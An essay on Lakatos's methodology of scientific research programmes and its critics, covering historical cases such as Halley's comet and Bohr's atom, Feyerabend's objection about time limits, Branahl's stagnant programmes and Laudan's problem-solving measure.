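A programme can progress even if observation refutes every theory in it, because neither condition for progress depends on whether the theories are true. Scientists compare what two theories predict and then check which of the new predictions succeed, though both theories may also make predictions that fail. When Galle found Neptune, he confirmed the version of Newton's theory with eight planets and refuted the version with seven. Lakatos argues more generally that whatever verifies one version of a programme also refutes the version before it.

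In his BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that all theories "are born refuted and die refuted". When Newton published the *Principia*, astronomers already knew that he could not properly explain the Moon's motion. The physicist Walter Kaufmann announced results that contradicted special relativity in the same year that Einstein published it. If scientists dropped every theory with a known counterexample, they would have none left. Counting easy confirmations is no better as a standard, because watching another dropped stone fall teaches nobody anything about Newton's theory.

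In his 1968 paper, Lakatos required every new theory to predict more than the last, but he asked only that observation confirm the new predictions "intermittently". In his imaginary case of a straying planet, each proposal adds a testable claim, from the unseen planet to the fault in the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Even if observers confirm only the last proposal, Lakatos counts the whole episode as an outstanding success. His leniency is reasonable because confirmation often depends on instruments or mathematics that do not exist yet.

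Lakatos never says how long the gaps between successes may be. The search for Vulcan looked just like his imaginary example, but without the eventual success. In 1880 a fair observer could have said that astronomers kept making testable proposals about Mercury and that none had succeeded so far. Whether the programme was between successes or degenerating depended on what they found later.

A verdict reached while a programme is still under way can also turn out badly. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, rated two programmes that try to explain why groups differ in their scores on intelligence tests. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported that later generations had scored far higher than their parents and grandparents, a difference that heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of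 Philosophy describes Urbach's paper as something of an "own goal" for Lakatos's method. Lakatos always allowed that a degenerating programme might recover, so the reversal does not contradict him, but it suggests that his ratings are a weak guide to how a programme will later perform.

### Halley's comet

Halley's comet was Lakatos's favourite example of a novel prediction. In his radio talk, he said that in 1686 most people took comets for warnings from an angry God, while a few followed Kepler in thinking that comets move in straight lines. On Newton's theory, some comets travel on open curves and never return, but others travel on long ellipses and do. Edmond Halley used the theory to predict that one comet would come back. According to Lakatos, Halley calculated the return "to the minute", seventy-two years ahead.

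The real history is less tidy but makes a better example. Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path, and in 1705 he predicted a return in about 1758. Someone who knew no physics could have made a similar prediction by repeating the gaps between the earlier visits, which were about 76.2 and 74.9 years. This would have put the comet's closest approach to the Sun between August 1757 and November 1758. Clairaut, who had once wanted to change the law of gravitation, used it to make a better prediction. With Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, he calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet. In November 1758 he announced that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March.

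Clairaut's date was off by about a month, but it was closer than anyone could have got by repeating the intervals between earlier returns, and nobody could have derived it from Kepler's straight lines. Lakatos wanted scientists to look for this kind of difference. The astronomers got the date by improving an extension, the list of bodies that pull on the comet, without changing the core.

### Bohr's atom

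Bohr's model of the atom shows that a programme can progress even when its core contradicts itself. Ernest Rutherford had concluded that an atom has a small, heavy nucleus with electrons around it. According to the accepted theory of electricity and magnetism, an electron circling a nucleus gives off light continuously, loses energy and spirals inwards within a tiny fraction of a second. Bohr used ordinary mechanics to calculate the orbits, but assumed that an electron in certain orbits gives off no light.

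For hydrogen, the calculation is short. Let m be the electron's mass, e its charge, v its speed and r the radius of a circular orbit. The electrical attraction keeps the electron in its orbit, and Bohr allowed only orbits whose angular momentum is a whole number n times h/2π:

mv²/r = e²/r² and mvr = nh/2π.

Solving these for the energy gives

Eₙ = −2π²me⁴/(n²h²).

When an electron drops from orbit n₁ to a lower orbit n₂, the atom emits light with energy hν equal to the difference, so the frequency is

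ν = (2π²me⁴/h³)(1/n₂² − 1/n₁²).

With n₂ = 2, this is the formula Johann Balmer found in 1885 for the visible lines of hydrogen. With n₂ = 4 and n₂ = 5, it gives lines far in the infrared that nobody had seen. Experimenters found them in 1922 and 1924.

Bohr also made a prediction about helium. Astronomers and physicists had credited a certain group of lines to hydrogen, but Bohr said they came from helium atoms that had lost one electron. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which multiplies the frequencies by four. In Rutherford's laboratory, Evan Evans found the lines in helium that showed no trace of hydrogen's usual lines. The astronomer Alfred Fowler then objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016, not 4. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, when really it and the electron both move around their common centre of gravity. With this correction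 the ratio becomes

4 × (1 + m/M_H)/(1 + m/M_He) ≈ 4.0016,

where M_H and M_He are the masses of the two nuclei. Newton had made the same improvement to his model of the Sun and a single planet. In both cases the positive heuristic was already clear, and Bohr used it to turn Fowler's objection into a confirmation.

The contradiction at the core of Bohr's theory causes a problem for Lakatos's definitions. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a physicist could derive any prediction from the theory, and comparing its content with that of another theory would make no sense. Popper rejected inconsistent theories for this reason. Lakatos thought scientists may put a contradiction into "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" and carry on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he needed a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement, though he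 never clearly said so. In practice, Bohr's followers knew which equations to use for the orbits and which for the jumps, and they did not combine the two to derive nonsense. Lakatos still thought the contradiction had to be removed eventually, because science aims at truth and a contradictory theory can't be true. Physicists removed it in 1925 and 1926, when they replaced Bohr's model with quantum mechanics.

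### The charge against Marxism

Lakatos's main example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. In his radio talk he listed four Marxist predictions that he thought had failed: that the working class would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised country, that socialist societies would be free of revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. These predictions were bold, so early Marxism met the theoretical condition but failed the empirical one.

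Lakatos's more serious charge is that Marxists then explained events only after they happened and predicted nothing new with their explanations. They explained rising wages with a theory of imperialism, and they found explanations for the revolution in backward Russia, the uprisings in Berlin and Budapest, the events in Prague in 1968, and the quarrel between Russia and China. If he is right, Marxism had come to fail the theoretical condition as well.

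Lakatos went through Marxism's extensions very quickly in his talk. Lenin's theory of imperialism, for instance, implied that the capitalist powers would keep fighting one another over territory and markets. A careful judge would identify what each extension newly predicted and check whether it happened. Marxism might still do badly on this test, but Lakatos did not carry it out there.

Lakatos was also not a neutral judge of Marxism. He had helped to build the communist state in Hungary, which later sent him to a prison camp, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he wanted a criterion that put Soviet Marxism outside science. His verdict may still be right, but it gives little support to his criteria, because he chose them partly to reach it.

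### What counts as a novel fact

Both conditions depend on what counts as novel. At first Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it yet and neither a rival programme nor common opinion predicted it. This rule prevents people from taking credit for theories built around facts they already had. But astronomers had known about the extra 43 arcseconds in Mercury's motion for decades before 1915, so under this rule Einstein's general theory of relativity would earn no credit for explaining them, although most physicists thought this was one of the theory's greatest successes.

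Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos's, proposed amending the definition of a novel fact. Under his version, a fact is novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and it is either unknown or known but not something the core was designed to explain. Lakatos accepted this in a paper he wrote with Zahar on the Copernican revolution, published in 1976, after Lakatos's death. Zahar argued that Mercury's orbit counted as novel because Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems.

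The same reasoning helps explain why astronomers were right to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy. People had known since antiquity that Venus never appears far from the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, needed a special assumption to tie Venus's motion to the Sun's. Copernicus could derive the fact from the arrangement of the planets, since Venus circles the Sun on a smaller orbit than the Earth's. Under Lakatos's original definition, this would not count in Copernicus's favour, because the fact was already known.

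Zahar introduced his amendment to deal with the awkward case of Mercury, but it also changes the verdict on other cases, such as that of Copernicus, which historians can examine for themselves. It is therefore better than a repair that fixes only Mercury, though some might call it ad hoc because of its origin.

The main objection to the amendment is that it makes novelty depend on the theorist's biography. Alan Musgrave raised this objection in *Logical versus Historical Theories of Confirmation* (1974). Suppose two physicists independently arrive at the same theory, the first by trying to explain Mercury's orbit and the second by thinking about falling lifts. On Zahar's view, the orbit would support the theory only for the second physicist, although both have written down the same equations. This is hard to reconcile with Lakatos's statement in his radio talk that a theory's scientific value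 is "independent of the human mind which creates it".

The objection applies to Einstein's actual history. He wrote to a friend in December 1907 that he was working on a new theory of gravitation and hoped to explain Mercury's motion with it. In 1913 he and Michele Besso tested an early version against the orbit and got only 18 arcseconds a century. Lakatos and Zahar call Mercury's orbit an unexpected present from Karl Schwarzschild, who solved Einstein's equations exactly. But Einstein had already calculated the 43 arcseconds in November 1915, some weeks before Schwarzschild's solution. If novelty depends on what a theorist hoped to explain, Mercury's orbit may not count as novel even by Zahar's test.

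John Worrall, who studied under Lakatos and later co-edited his papers, offered a version that depends much less on anyone's hopes. He asked whether scientists needed the fact to build that particular theory, and above all whether they used it to set an adjustable number. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength λ of a given beam. A physicist can find it by sending the beam through two narrow slits a distance d apart and measuring the spacing s of the bright bands on a screen at distance D, since s = λD/d for small angles. Because the physicist used this result to set λ, it gives the general wave theory no extra support. But the physicist can then use λ to predict the pattern from a single slit, and that prediction could fail.

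Worrall's version clearly implies that Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory but not Hall's law. Hall chose his exponent to fit that orbit, so his law needed a separate test, and it later failed one based on the Moon's motion. Einstein could not adjust any number in his theory to get 43 arcseconds, so it doesn't matter what he was hoping for in 1907.

This is the best of the three versions, but some history still matters. Einstein gave up his 1913 theory for several reasons, and the wrong figure for Mercury was one of them. A scientist can fit a theory to a fact without adjusting any number, by throwing away each version that misses it. If someone tries twenty theories and publishes only the one that fits, the fit is less impressive than it looks. To judge the fit, other people need to know what the scientist tried and dropped. Records can show this, so it is easier to establish than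 the scientist's motives.

Musgrave preferred to ignore how the theorist arrived at the theory and ask only whether the best existing rival already predicted the fact. By that test alone, however, Hall's law would get credit for Mercury's orbit, because Newton's original law did not predict the extra 43 arcseconds. Worrall's question about adjustable numbers is still needed to exclude such cases.

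### Programmes that make no predictions

Some programmes are not intended to make predictions, so they cannot be judged by whether they predict novel facts. Lakatos seems to have worked out what degeneration means for such a programme before he applied the idea to science. His example was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory.

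Carnap had been arguing with Popper about inductive logic for years, and most philosophers thought Carnap had won. Popper's attempted refutations had failed, and Carnap was a much more careful writer. Lakatos accepted all of this in *Changes in the Problem of Inductive Logic* (1968) but still thought Carnap's programme was in decline.

A simple case shows what worried him. Suppose someone draws n balls from an urn and every one is red. On one of Carnap's rules, the probability that the next ball is red is

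(n + 1)/(n + 2),

and the probability that the next N balls are all red is

(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

After 1,000 red balls, the probability that the next one is red is about 0.999. But the probability that the next million are all red is only about 0.001, and it falls towards zero as the number of future balls grows. A law of nature covers an unlimited number of cases, so its probability under this rule is zero, however much evidence supports it.

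Carnap responded by replacing the probability that a law is true everywhere with the probability that it will hold in the next case, which he thought was all an engineer needs when building a bridge. He and his followers then worked on how to choose among the many possible rules for calculating this probability, which differ in how quickly the evidence outweighs the starting assumptions. They solved some of these problems, but each solution raised more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the programme seemed busy and successful to its members while it drifted from its original aim.

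Lakatos counted a change of problem as progress when people failed to solve their original problem but solved a more important one on the way. A problem-shift degenerates when people solve only problems that are less interesting than the one they started with. In the extreme case, they solve only problems that they created while working on the original one.

This leaves open who judges what is interesting, and Lakatos gave no method for deciding. He saw Carnap's move to the next case as a retreat because he thought science is about theories, while Carnap thought the next case was what mattered in practice. They could have agreed on every theorem and still disagreed about this. Lakatos may also have given up on the original problem too soon. In the mid-1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, working in the same tradition, devised rules that allow a general law to have a probability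 above zero.

Lakatos later returned to a version of Carnap's question. In a 1974 paper, he complained that Popper had given no reason to think that theories which pass severe tests are closer to the truth, and he asked for a "whiff of 'inductivism'" to connect the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos's own account had the same gap, since he needed some reason to think that a progressive programme is more likely to be near the truth than a degenerating one. Without such a reason, a record of novel predictions, however impressive, is no reason to believe the theory.

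Members of a programme are poor judges of whether its problems are interesting, because they have spent years on them. Outsiders may not understand the problems well enough to judge. It is easier to check whether the programme created the problems it works on, by asking whether anyone would want the answers if the programme had never existed. For example, people would want to know how far the evidence supports Newton's theory even if Carnap had never written, but few people outside his school needed to know which of his rules to choose.

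Even this check can mislead. Bernhard Riemann developed a general geometry of curved spaces in 1854, when physicists had little use for it, and Einstein needed it sixty years later. So a judge can reasonably say that a programme now solves only its own problems, but not that its answers will never be wanted. It helps if the members have written down their original problem, because people in neighbouring fields can then say whether the new problem would be useful to them.

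### Dropping a programme that has no rival

Philosophers disagree about whether Lakatos would let anyone abandon a degenerating programme before a better one exists. His general statements suggest that he would not. In his 1968 paper he wrote that there "must be no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory", though he added a footnote promising a slight qualification. When he discussed cores that no observation can refute, he also allowed elimination only if the programme degenerates in the long run and a better rival is available. In the radio talk five years later he said that "there is no refutation without a better theory".

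The philosopher Ian Hacking took Lakatos to mean that scientists should never abandon a programme until a better one is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this reading, because it would require people to go on accepting a theory with every sign of being false merely because nobody had thought of another. It also cites Marxism, which Lakatos seems to have thought people may give up, even though he named no better theory about the future of capitalism and probably believed that nobody could have one. On the encyclopedia's reading, Lakatos observed that scientists seldom abandon a programme until something better comes along, but did not clearly say that they never should.

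The explicit statements support Hacking, but the case of Marxism favours the encyclopedia. Part of the conflict disappears if "elimination" means replacing a theory within science as a whole. Lakatos set a demanding standard for this. As Allan summarises it, a programme supersedes its rival only if it is progressing while the rival degenerates and it also explains the rival's earlier successes. By definition, a programme with no rival cannot be superseded, but people can still see that it is degenerating by comparing each new theory with the one before it, and they can stop believing in it without a replacement.

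Individual scientists do not have to wait for a replacement programme either. Lakatos noted that when a programme runs into difficulties, most of its members will shelve it or move to one where success comes more easily. He thought this was inevitable and did not think it showed that the programme was finished.

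## Feyerabend's objection that no rule says when to stop

Lakatos allowed scientists to leave a degenerating programme or stay with it, but he never said how long they could stay. Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher who taught for many years at Berkeley, thought this omission ruined the whole method. He and Lakatos were close friends and planned to argue the matter out in a joint book, *For and Against Method*, in which Feyerabend would attack the idea that science follows rational rules and Lakatos would defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* records that Lakatos's death in 1974 ended the plan. Feyerabend published his half in 1975 as *Against Method* and dedicated it to Lakatos, "Friend and Fellow-Anarchist". The dedication was a joke, but it also expressed his objection, because he thought Lakatos had done away with the rules of science without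 saying so, while presenting himself as a defender of law and order.

### The dilemma

Feyerabend agreed with Lakatos on much. In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), he wrote that science needs both tenacity, which lets people keep an idea despite difficulties, and proliferation, which lets them introduce new ideas even when the accepted view seems flawless. He credited Lakatos with seeing that both go on all the time, whereas Kuhn had assigned them to separate periods. He disputed Lakatos's historical evidence and his view that modern science was superior to myth or Aristotle's science, but the dilemma concerns Lakatos's standards for judging programmes.

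His argument has five steps:

1. Lakatos gives a new theory time to develop, because a theory full of faults may improve.
2. He therefore judges a programme only in the long run, after its revisions have succeeded or failed.
3. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance. So the verdict has practical force only if someone adds a time limit, after which scientists must drop the programme.
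4. If there is a time limit, scientists will sometimes drop a programme that would have recovered. This was Lakatos's own complaint about Popper's strict rule. Feyerabend asks, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"
5. If there is no time limit, the standards forbid nothing, because a scientist can always answer that it is too early to tell.

Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards are either empty or open to much the same criticism that had led Lakatos to propose them.

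Two cases show how hard it is to choose a limit. If scientists had to drop any idea that went fifty years without success, chemists would have abandoned Prout's hypothesis in 1865, decades before Rutherford and Soddy's work partly vindicated it. Astronomers could have gone on looking for Vulcan until 1909. A longer limit would have given chemists more time with Prout's hypothesis, but astronomers would have wasted more time on Vulcan.

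Feyerabend took the argument further in chapter 16 of *Against Method*. The blog post *Feyerabend 16* (2018) reproduces much of the chapter. He wrote that if it is unwise to reject a faulty new theory, because it might grow, it is also unwise to reject a declining programme, because it might recover. He compared such a programme to a caterpillar just before the butterfly emerges. He said of a scientist who stays in a degenerating programme that "there is no rational way of showing that his actions are unreasonable".

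Feyerabend is right that any exact limit would be arbitrary, but an arbitrary limit can still be useful. A bank that writes off a loan after ninety days of missed payments could have chosen eighty days or a hundred. It will sometimes give up on a borrower who would have paid on the ninety-first day, but it will do better than a bank that never writes off a loan. Waiting has drawbacks too, since people who spend ten years on one programme can't spend them on another.

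The argument also depends on how similar the case for patience with an old programme is to the case for patience with a new one. Feyerabend called them "almost identical", since either programme might improve. But another reason for patience with a new programme is that nobody has had a chance to develop or test it, and this reason weakens with each failed extension. By 1880, an astronomer who proposed another search for Vulcan could no longer say that nobody had looked properly. So others can reasonably criticise a scientist for staying with a programme, even if they can't say exactly when staying became a mistake.

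### Appraisal without advice

Lakatos replied by separating appraisal from advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that a philosopher of science should rate how a programme has done so far, but should not tell scientists or their funders what to do about it. His one requirement was that the members of a programme keep an honest public record of its successes and failures. They may stay in a degenerating programme if they admit that it has stopped making new predictions or that its predictions have failed.

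An astronomer in 1880 could therefore have gone on searching for Vulcan, as long as he told his colleagues and patrons that twenty years of searching had produced no confirmed sighting and did not count each new search as progress. Feyerabend overstated his case when he called any choice compatible with Lakatos's method, because the method does forbid something. But the rule only restricts what scientists say about their programme, so one who reports every failure honestly can keep working on it for life.

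In *Against Method*, Feyerabend accepted that Lakatos's standards help a scientist see what situation he is in, but complained that they don't influence what the scientist then does and only supply words for describing the results afterwards. He had already called such standards a "verbal ornament" in *Consolations*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Lakatos's position to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone.

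Feyerabend also noticed that Lakatos sometimes went beyond appraising programmes and gave advice. In *The History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos wrote that journal editors should generally refuse papers from people who cling to a degenerating programme, and that research foundations should refuse them money. This advice is severe because few scientists can carry on without funding or a journal that will publish them, and it brings back the risk of ending a programme that would have recovered. Feyerabend attributed such passages to rhetoric and said that Lakatos had not yet got used to his own liberal proposals.

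If standards don't determine when scientists give up an idea, something else must. In *Consolations*, Feyerabend listed some possible causes: a well-known figure changes his mind, an influential scientist dies without leaving a strong school behind, younger people can't be bothered to follow their elders, or a powerful institution outside science pushes research in a new direction. He thought that the majority in a science often changes its views in this way, though he did not claim that these are good reasons. He also thought it too optimistic to expect argument to change the views of people who dislike criticism.

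Lakatos's reply meets only part of the objection, because he does not explain why anyone should act on a programme's poor record. An appraisal can be useful even if it does not tell anyone what to do. A student choosing a doctoral subject, for example, would want to know that a programme had confirmed nothing new for twenty years. But that record should affect her choice only if programmes that have done badly tend to keep doing badly. Lakatos gave no argument that they do, or that progressive programmes are closer to the truth.

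Feyerabend sent Lakatos drafts of the argument for about six years, so Lakatos had time to answer. In the surviving letters, Lakatos cheerfully threatens to take Feyerabend to pieces, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed counterargument in them and regards the problem as still open.

### Musgrave's advice to the community

Alan Musgrave, a student of Lakatos's, tried to supply the missing answer after Lakatos died. In *Method or Madness?* (1976), he asked whether the methodology of research programmes can "be rescued from epistemological anarchism". He proposed addressing its advice to the scientific community instead of to each scientist. An individual may reasonably stay in a degenerating programme, but the community should put most of its effort into progressive ones.

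Judging how a scientific community divides its effort avoids Feyerabend's dilemma, which depends on a choice between dropping a programme entirely and letting everyone continue. If ninety of a hundred researchers in a field work on a programme that has predicted nothing new for decades, while a successful rival has only ten, the community has divided its effort badly, even if none of the ninety acted unreasonably. Feyerabend's analogy with anarchy then fails, because the appraisal counts against some ways of running a science.

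A wrong verdict also does less damage if a few researchers stay when most leave, because the programme can still recover and the others can return when it does. Someone can still ask why the last few shouldn't wait a little longer, but letting them wait does little harm.

Musgrave's answer is still incomplete. "Most" doesn't specify how many people should stay, and working that out requires an estimate of each programme's chances. The advice is also of little use when there is no progressive programme to move to. Astronomers in 1880 had no better theory of gravity to work on, so a rule favouring progressive rivals would not have helped them with Mercury. And like any advice based on past performance, it assumes that the ratings are some guide to the future.

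### A verdict that did not last

In 1974 Urbach judged against the environmental programme in intelligence research, and Flynn's data later reversed that verdict. This is one of the few such ratings we can check against later evidence. Lakatos encouraged Urbach's paper and collaborated on it, so nobody could blame the result on an outsider's misunderstanding of the method.

Flynn's 1987 paper, *Massive IQ Gains in Fourteen Nations*, reported rises of between 5 and 25 points in a single generation. A population's genes change very little in that time, so environmental changes must have been able to produce differences of that size between groups of test-takers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this put the supposedly degenerating programme in the lead, thirteen years after Urbach's verdict.

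Despite the reversal, Urbach may still have read the evidence available in 1974 correctly, because a rating of past performance can be accurate even if the programme later recovers. But anyone who had treated his verdict as a forecast and moved money or people because of it would have been badly misled. The case shows that a verdict can fail to last even when the method's inventor helped to reach it, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

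### Branahl's third state

A programme may also fail to make progress because nobody can carry out the tests it needs. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that Lakatos had no proper category for this. Lakatos once used the word "stagnating", but he meant it as a criticism of programmes that explain discoveries only after others have made them. Branahl uses "stagnant" neutrally, for a programme that nobody can now rate as progressive or degenerating because there is too little evidence either way. He sets four criteria, all of which a programme must meet:

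1. *Pure theorising.* The programme has gone so long without empirical success that its own members see this as a problem and no longer regard it as a normal gap between successes.
2. *Singularity.* No rival is making progress on the same problem. If one were, the programme would be degenerating by comparison.
3. *Benign epistemic limits.* Something outside the researchers' control prevents the tests, such as the cost or reach of instruments, or perhaps the limits of human intelligence. False predictions, poor methods and badly posed problems don't count. Nor does a programme qualify if it has simply answered all its questions.
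4. *Scientific value.* The problem matters too much for scientists to abandon it. Branahl takes continued funding and a new generation of active researchers as signs of this.

His main examples come from fundamental physics. The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and three of the four known forces. Experimenters found its last missing particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012. Since the 1970s, physicists have proposed more than a hundred theories that go beyond it, and no experiment has confirmed any of them.

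Some of these theories predict particles that no existing machine could produce. Today's colliders reach collision energies of roughly 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), but the three forces might merge only at about 10¹⁵ GeV. The proposed Future Circular Collider might reach 10⁵ GeV in around forty years, at a cost of some 20 billion dollars. Branahl's very generous estimate for a different technology is 10⁷ GeV, still a hundred million times too low.

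Another example is quantum gravity, the attempt to combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum theory. String theory and loop quantum gravity are two approaches to it. Neither has experimental evidence, and physicists have no widely accepted idea for how to get any. Branahl relaxes his singularity criterion here because the same obstacle holds up both approaches and neither has undermined the other.

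Branahl does not excuse all of fundamental physics. Many versions of supersymmetry, which gives each known particle a partner, predicted particles within reach of existing machines. Experimenters did not find them, so he counts those versions as degenerating. He also doubts whether some of the puzzles that motivate the new theories are real problems.

The philosopher Richard Dawid has proposed a bolder response to the lack of tests. In his no-alternatives argument, he claims that if scientists have searched hard for a rival to a theory and found none, they have some reason to believe the theory. Branahl does not accept this as a substitute for experiment, and uses the absence of a rival only to show that a programme is not losing to one. His caution seems right, since there may be no rival simply because few people have had the time or money to develop one.

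Branahl concedes that "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins", and instead of setting a time limit, he leaves each field to sense when the wait has become too long. But he gives a reason not to treat all long waits alike. A failed test is evidence against a programme's current extensions, while a test that nobody can run is no evidence. This distinction is useful, and it means that many failing programmes don't count as stagnant. The search for Vulcan, for example, was not stagnant, because astronomers had telescopes good enough to look for the planet and repeatedly did not find it.

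But members of a failing programme can sometimes make it look stagnant. When a collider does not produce a predicted particle, a theorist can often adjust the theory so that the particle is too heavy for that collider. This adjustment resembles the suggestion that Vulcan is transparent. Branahl holds that stagnation and degeneration don't overlap, yet the adjustment moves the same idea from one category to the other without any success.

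Moving a prediction out of reach is not always a mistake, however. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Sixteenth-century astronomers saw no shift, and the followers of Copernicus replied that the stars were too far away for anyone to notice it. They were right, but nobody convincingly measured the shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

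The other criteria also leave room for excuses. Branahl avoids finding rivals within particle physics by treating its many proposed theories as extensions of one programme with a common core. Someone who defines the core broadly enough can make almost any programme seem to have no rivals. And if funding is a sign of scientific value, people can call a programme stagnant because it is still funded, then keep funding it because it is called stagnant.

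It is also unclear what anyone should do after making the diagnosis. Branahl thinks it gives researchers a reason to carry on, or at least to pause without losing their reputation. But he also suggests that governments might delay very expensive projects, such as the Future Circular Collider, until the field shows signs of recovery. If low collision energies are preventing the tests, those signs may never appear without a more powerful collider.

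Stagnation may be permanent, so Feyerabend can ask his question again every year. A programme's members could answer him better by tying the label "stagnant" to an event instead of a date. They would say in advance which measurement they can't yet make, what instrument would make it possible, and what result would count against the programme. Copernicans could have said that better instruments should reveal a yearly shift in the positions of the nearer stars. Physicists who expect a new particle could give the range of energies in which it should appear, and agree to record any failed search as a failure before raising that range. The programme would then count as stagnant only until someone could run the test.

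## Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and working on it

A physicist might have good reasons to spend her whole career on string theory but no good reason to believe it, so the question of how long to wait may have different answers for her research and her beliefs. Larry Laudan, who denied that research traditions have a fixed core, also insisted that scientists decide separately whether to accept a theory, which means treating it as true or as the best available, and whether to pursue it, which means choosing to work on it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he gave each decision its own test and based both on how well a tradition solves problems.

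### Laudan's measure

We can tell that a theory solves a problem without knowing whether the theory is true. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, says that a theory solves an empirical problem if, together with the initial conditions, it entails a description of what needs explaining. By this definition, Ptolemy's theory solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, even though it was false.

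Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, sets out the measure that Laudan built on this idea. It has three parts:

- Solved problems are the empirical problems that the theory solves.
- Anomalies are empirical problems that the theory has not solved but a rival has. Laudan's meaning is unusual. Mercury's extra motion conflicted with Newton's theory from 1859, but Laudan would call it an unsolved problem until some rival accounted for it.
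- Conceptual problems are faults in the theory itself or in how it fits with other theories. A theory has an internal one if it is vague or contradicts itself, as Bohr's model of the atom did. It has an external one if it conflicts with another well-founded theory, or fails to support a theory that it ought to support.

If S, A and C are the weighted totals of these three kinds of problem, a theory's problem-solving effectiveness is

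E = S − A − C.

The weights reflect importance. A solved problem counts for more if it was an anomaly for another theory, if it concerns a process on which others depend, or if it is so general that solving it also solves narrower problems. Once one theory has solved a problem, it becomes important for all of that theory's rivals. An anomaly counts more against a theory the further the prediction is from the measurement and the longer the theory has failed to resolve it.

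Laudan judged whether to accept a tradition by the current value of E for its latest theories. For pursuit, he looked at how fast E had been changing. Over a period of k years, the rate of progress is

R = (E now − E k years ago) / k.

His rule was that scientists can always rationally pursue a tradition whose rate of progress is higher than that of its rivals.

An invented example shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose an old tradition has solved 40 problems, but only one of them in the last five years. A young tradition has solved six, all in the three years since it began. If every problem has the same weight and we ignore anomalies and conceptual problems for now, the results are:

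| | Problems solved | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old tradition | 40 | 1/5 = 0.2 a year |
| Young tradition | 6 | 6/3 = 2 a year |

A scientist who needs a theory to rely on today should accept the old one, which has solved nearly seven times as many problems as the young one. She can still reasonably work on the young one, which is solving problems ten times as fast. If both rates continued, the young one would need about nineteen years to catch up, so she could spend most of a career on it before she had good reason to accept it.

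Counting anomalies sharpens the contrast. Suppose the two traditions have solved entirely different problems. Each tradition's successes are then anomalies for the other, so the old one scores 40 − 6 = 34 and the young one 6 − 40 = −34. Almost any new tradition will start with a very low score, because its rivals have had time to solve problems it has not yet worked on. If scientists worked only on the tradition with the highest total score, nobody would develop a new one.

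Laudan thought the early followers of Copernicus were right to work on the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, but that anyone who accepted it in the sixteenth century was unreasonable, because the available evidence favoured its rivals. Critics objected that, on his view, the people who turned out to be wrong were more reasonable than those who turned out to be right. Laudan replied that what people can rationally accept depends on the evidence they have, and that later success doesn't change this. Critics also complained that he wanted to approve of work on the theory while faulting its acceptance, and he replied that the distinction was meant to allow both judgments.

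Laudan's distinction partly answers Feyerabend's objection to time limits. Scientists can stop accepting a theory without ending all work on it, so mistakenly withdrawing acceptance does much less damage. Feyerabend can still ask when the work itself should stop.

### Objections to the measure

Noretta Koertge asked how anyone could count solved problems, since Newton's theory gives a position for Uranus at every moment and so might seem to solve infinitely many. She also asked, in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1981), whether an almanac solves a scientific problem when it gives the date of the next full moon. Laudan answered the first question by counting only states of affairs that the theory entails and people have already observed, which are always finite in number. He thought this gave him an advantage over Popper and Lakatos, who had to compare everything that two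 theories imply.

A finite number can still be arbitrary. The return of Halley's comet could count as one problem, or each recorded position on its path could count as a separate one. If someone grouped the old tradition's 40 solved problems into five general ones, the young tradition would also lead on the total. Laudan admitted that he still needed to give clear criteria for telling problems apart and for weighing them, and he called his account a sketch.

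Weighting is harder still, because a research tradition influences which problems its members find important. Eighteenth-century chemists who thought burning materials released a substance called phlogiston mostly saw no need to explain why metals gain weight when they burn. According to Koertge, the chemists who replaced phlogiston with oxygen had little interest in the essence of metals, which their opponents wanted to explain. Each side could score higher by its own weights. Laudan's rule that a problem becomes important for everyone once a rival solves it helps somewhat, since the phlogiston chemists could not go on ignoring the weight gain, but it doesn't determine how important either problem is.

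Moser argues that Laudan's definitions are circular. Laudan says rational choices are those that increase progress, and progress consists of adequate solutions to problems. But he also says what counts as adequate depends on the standards of the time, so we seem to need a standard of rationality before we can measure progress. Laudan had already answered a similar charge. He argued that if we had to know a theory was good before crediting it with a solution, we could never use its solutions to show that it was good. He therefore counted a problem as solved whenever the theory entails the right result, whether or not we have other reasons to believe the theory.

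This answer removes the circle only if entailment is enough, but elsewhere Laudan says scientists have come to demand more precision. I think the circle is less serious than Moser suggests, because the standards can come from earlier work.

A chemist in 1780 could judge a new theory by the standards of measurement that chemists had learned in 1750, and the results might lead her successors to tighten those standards again.

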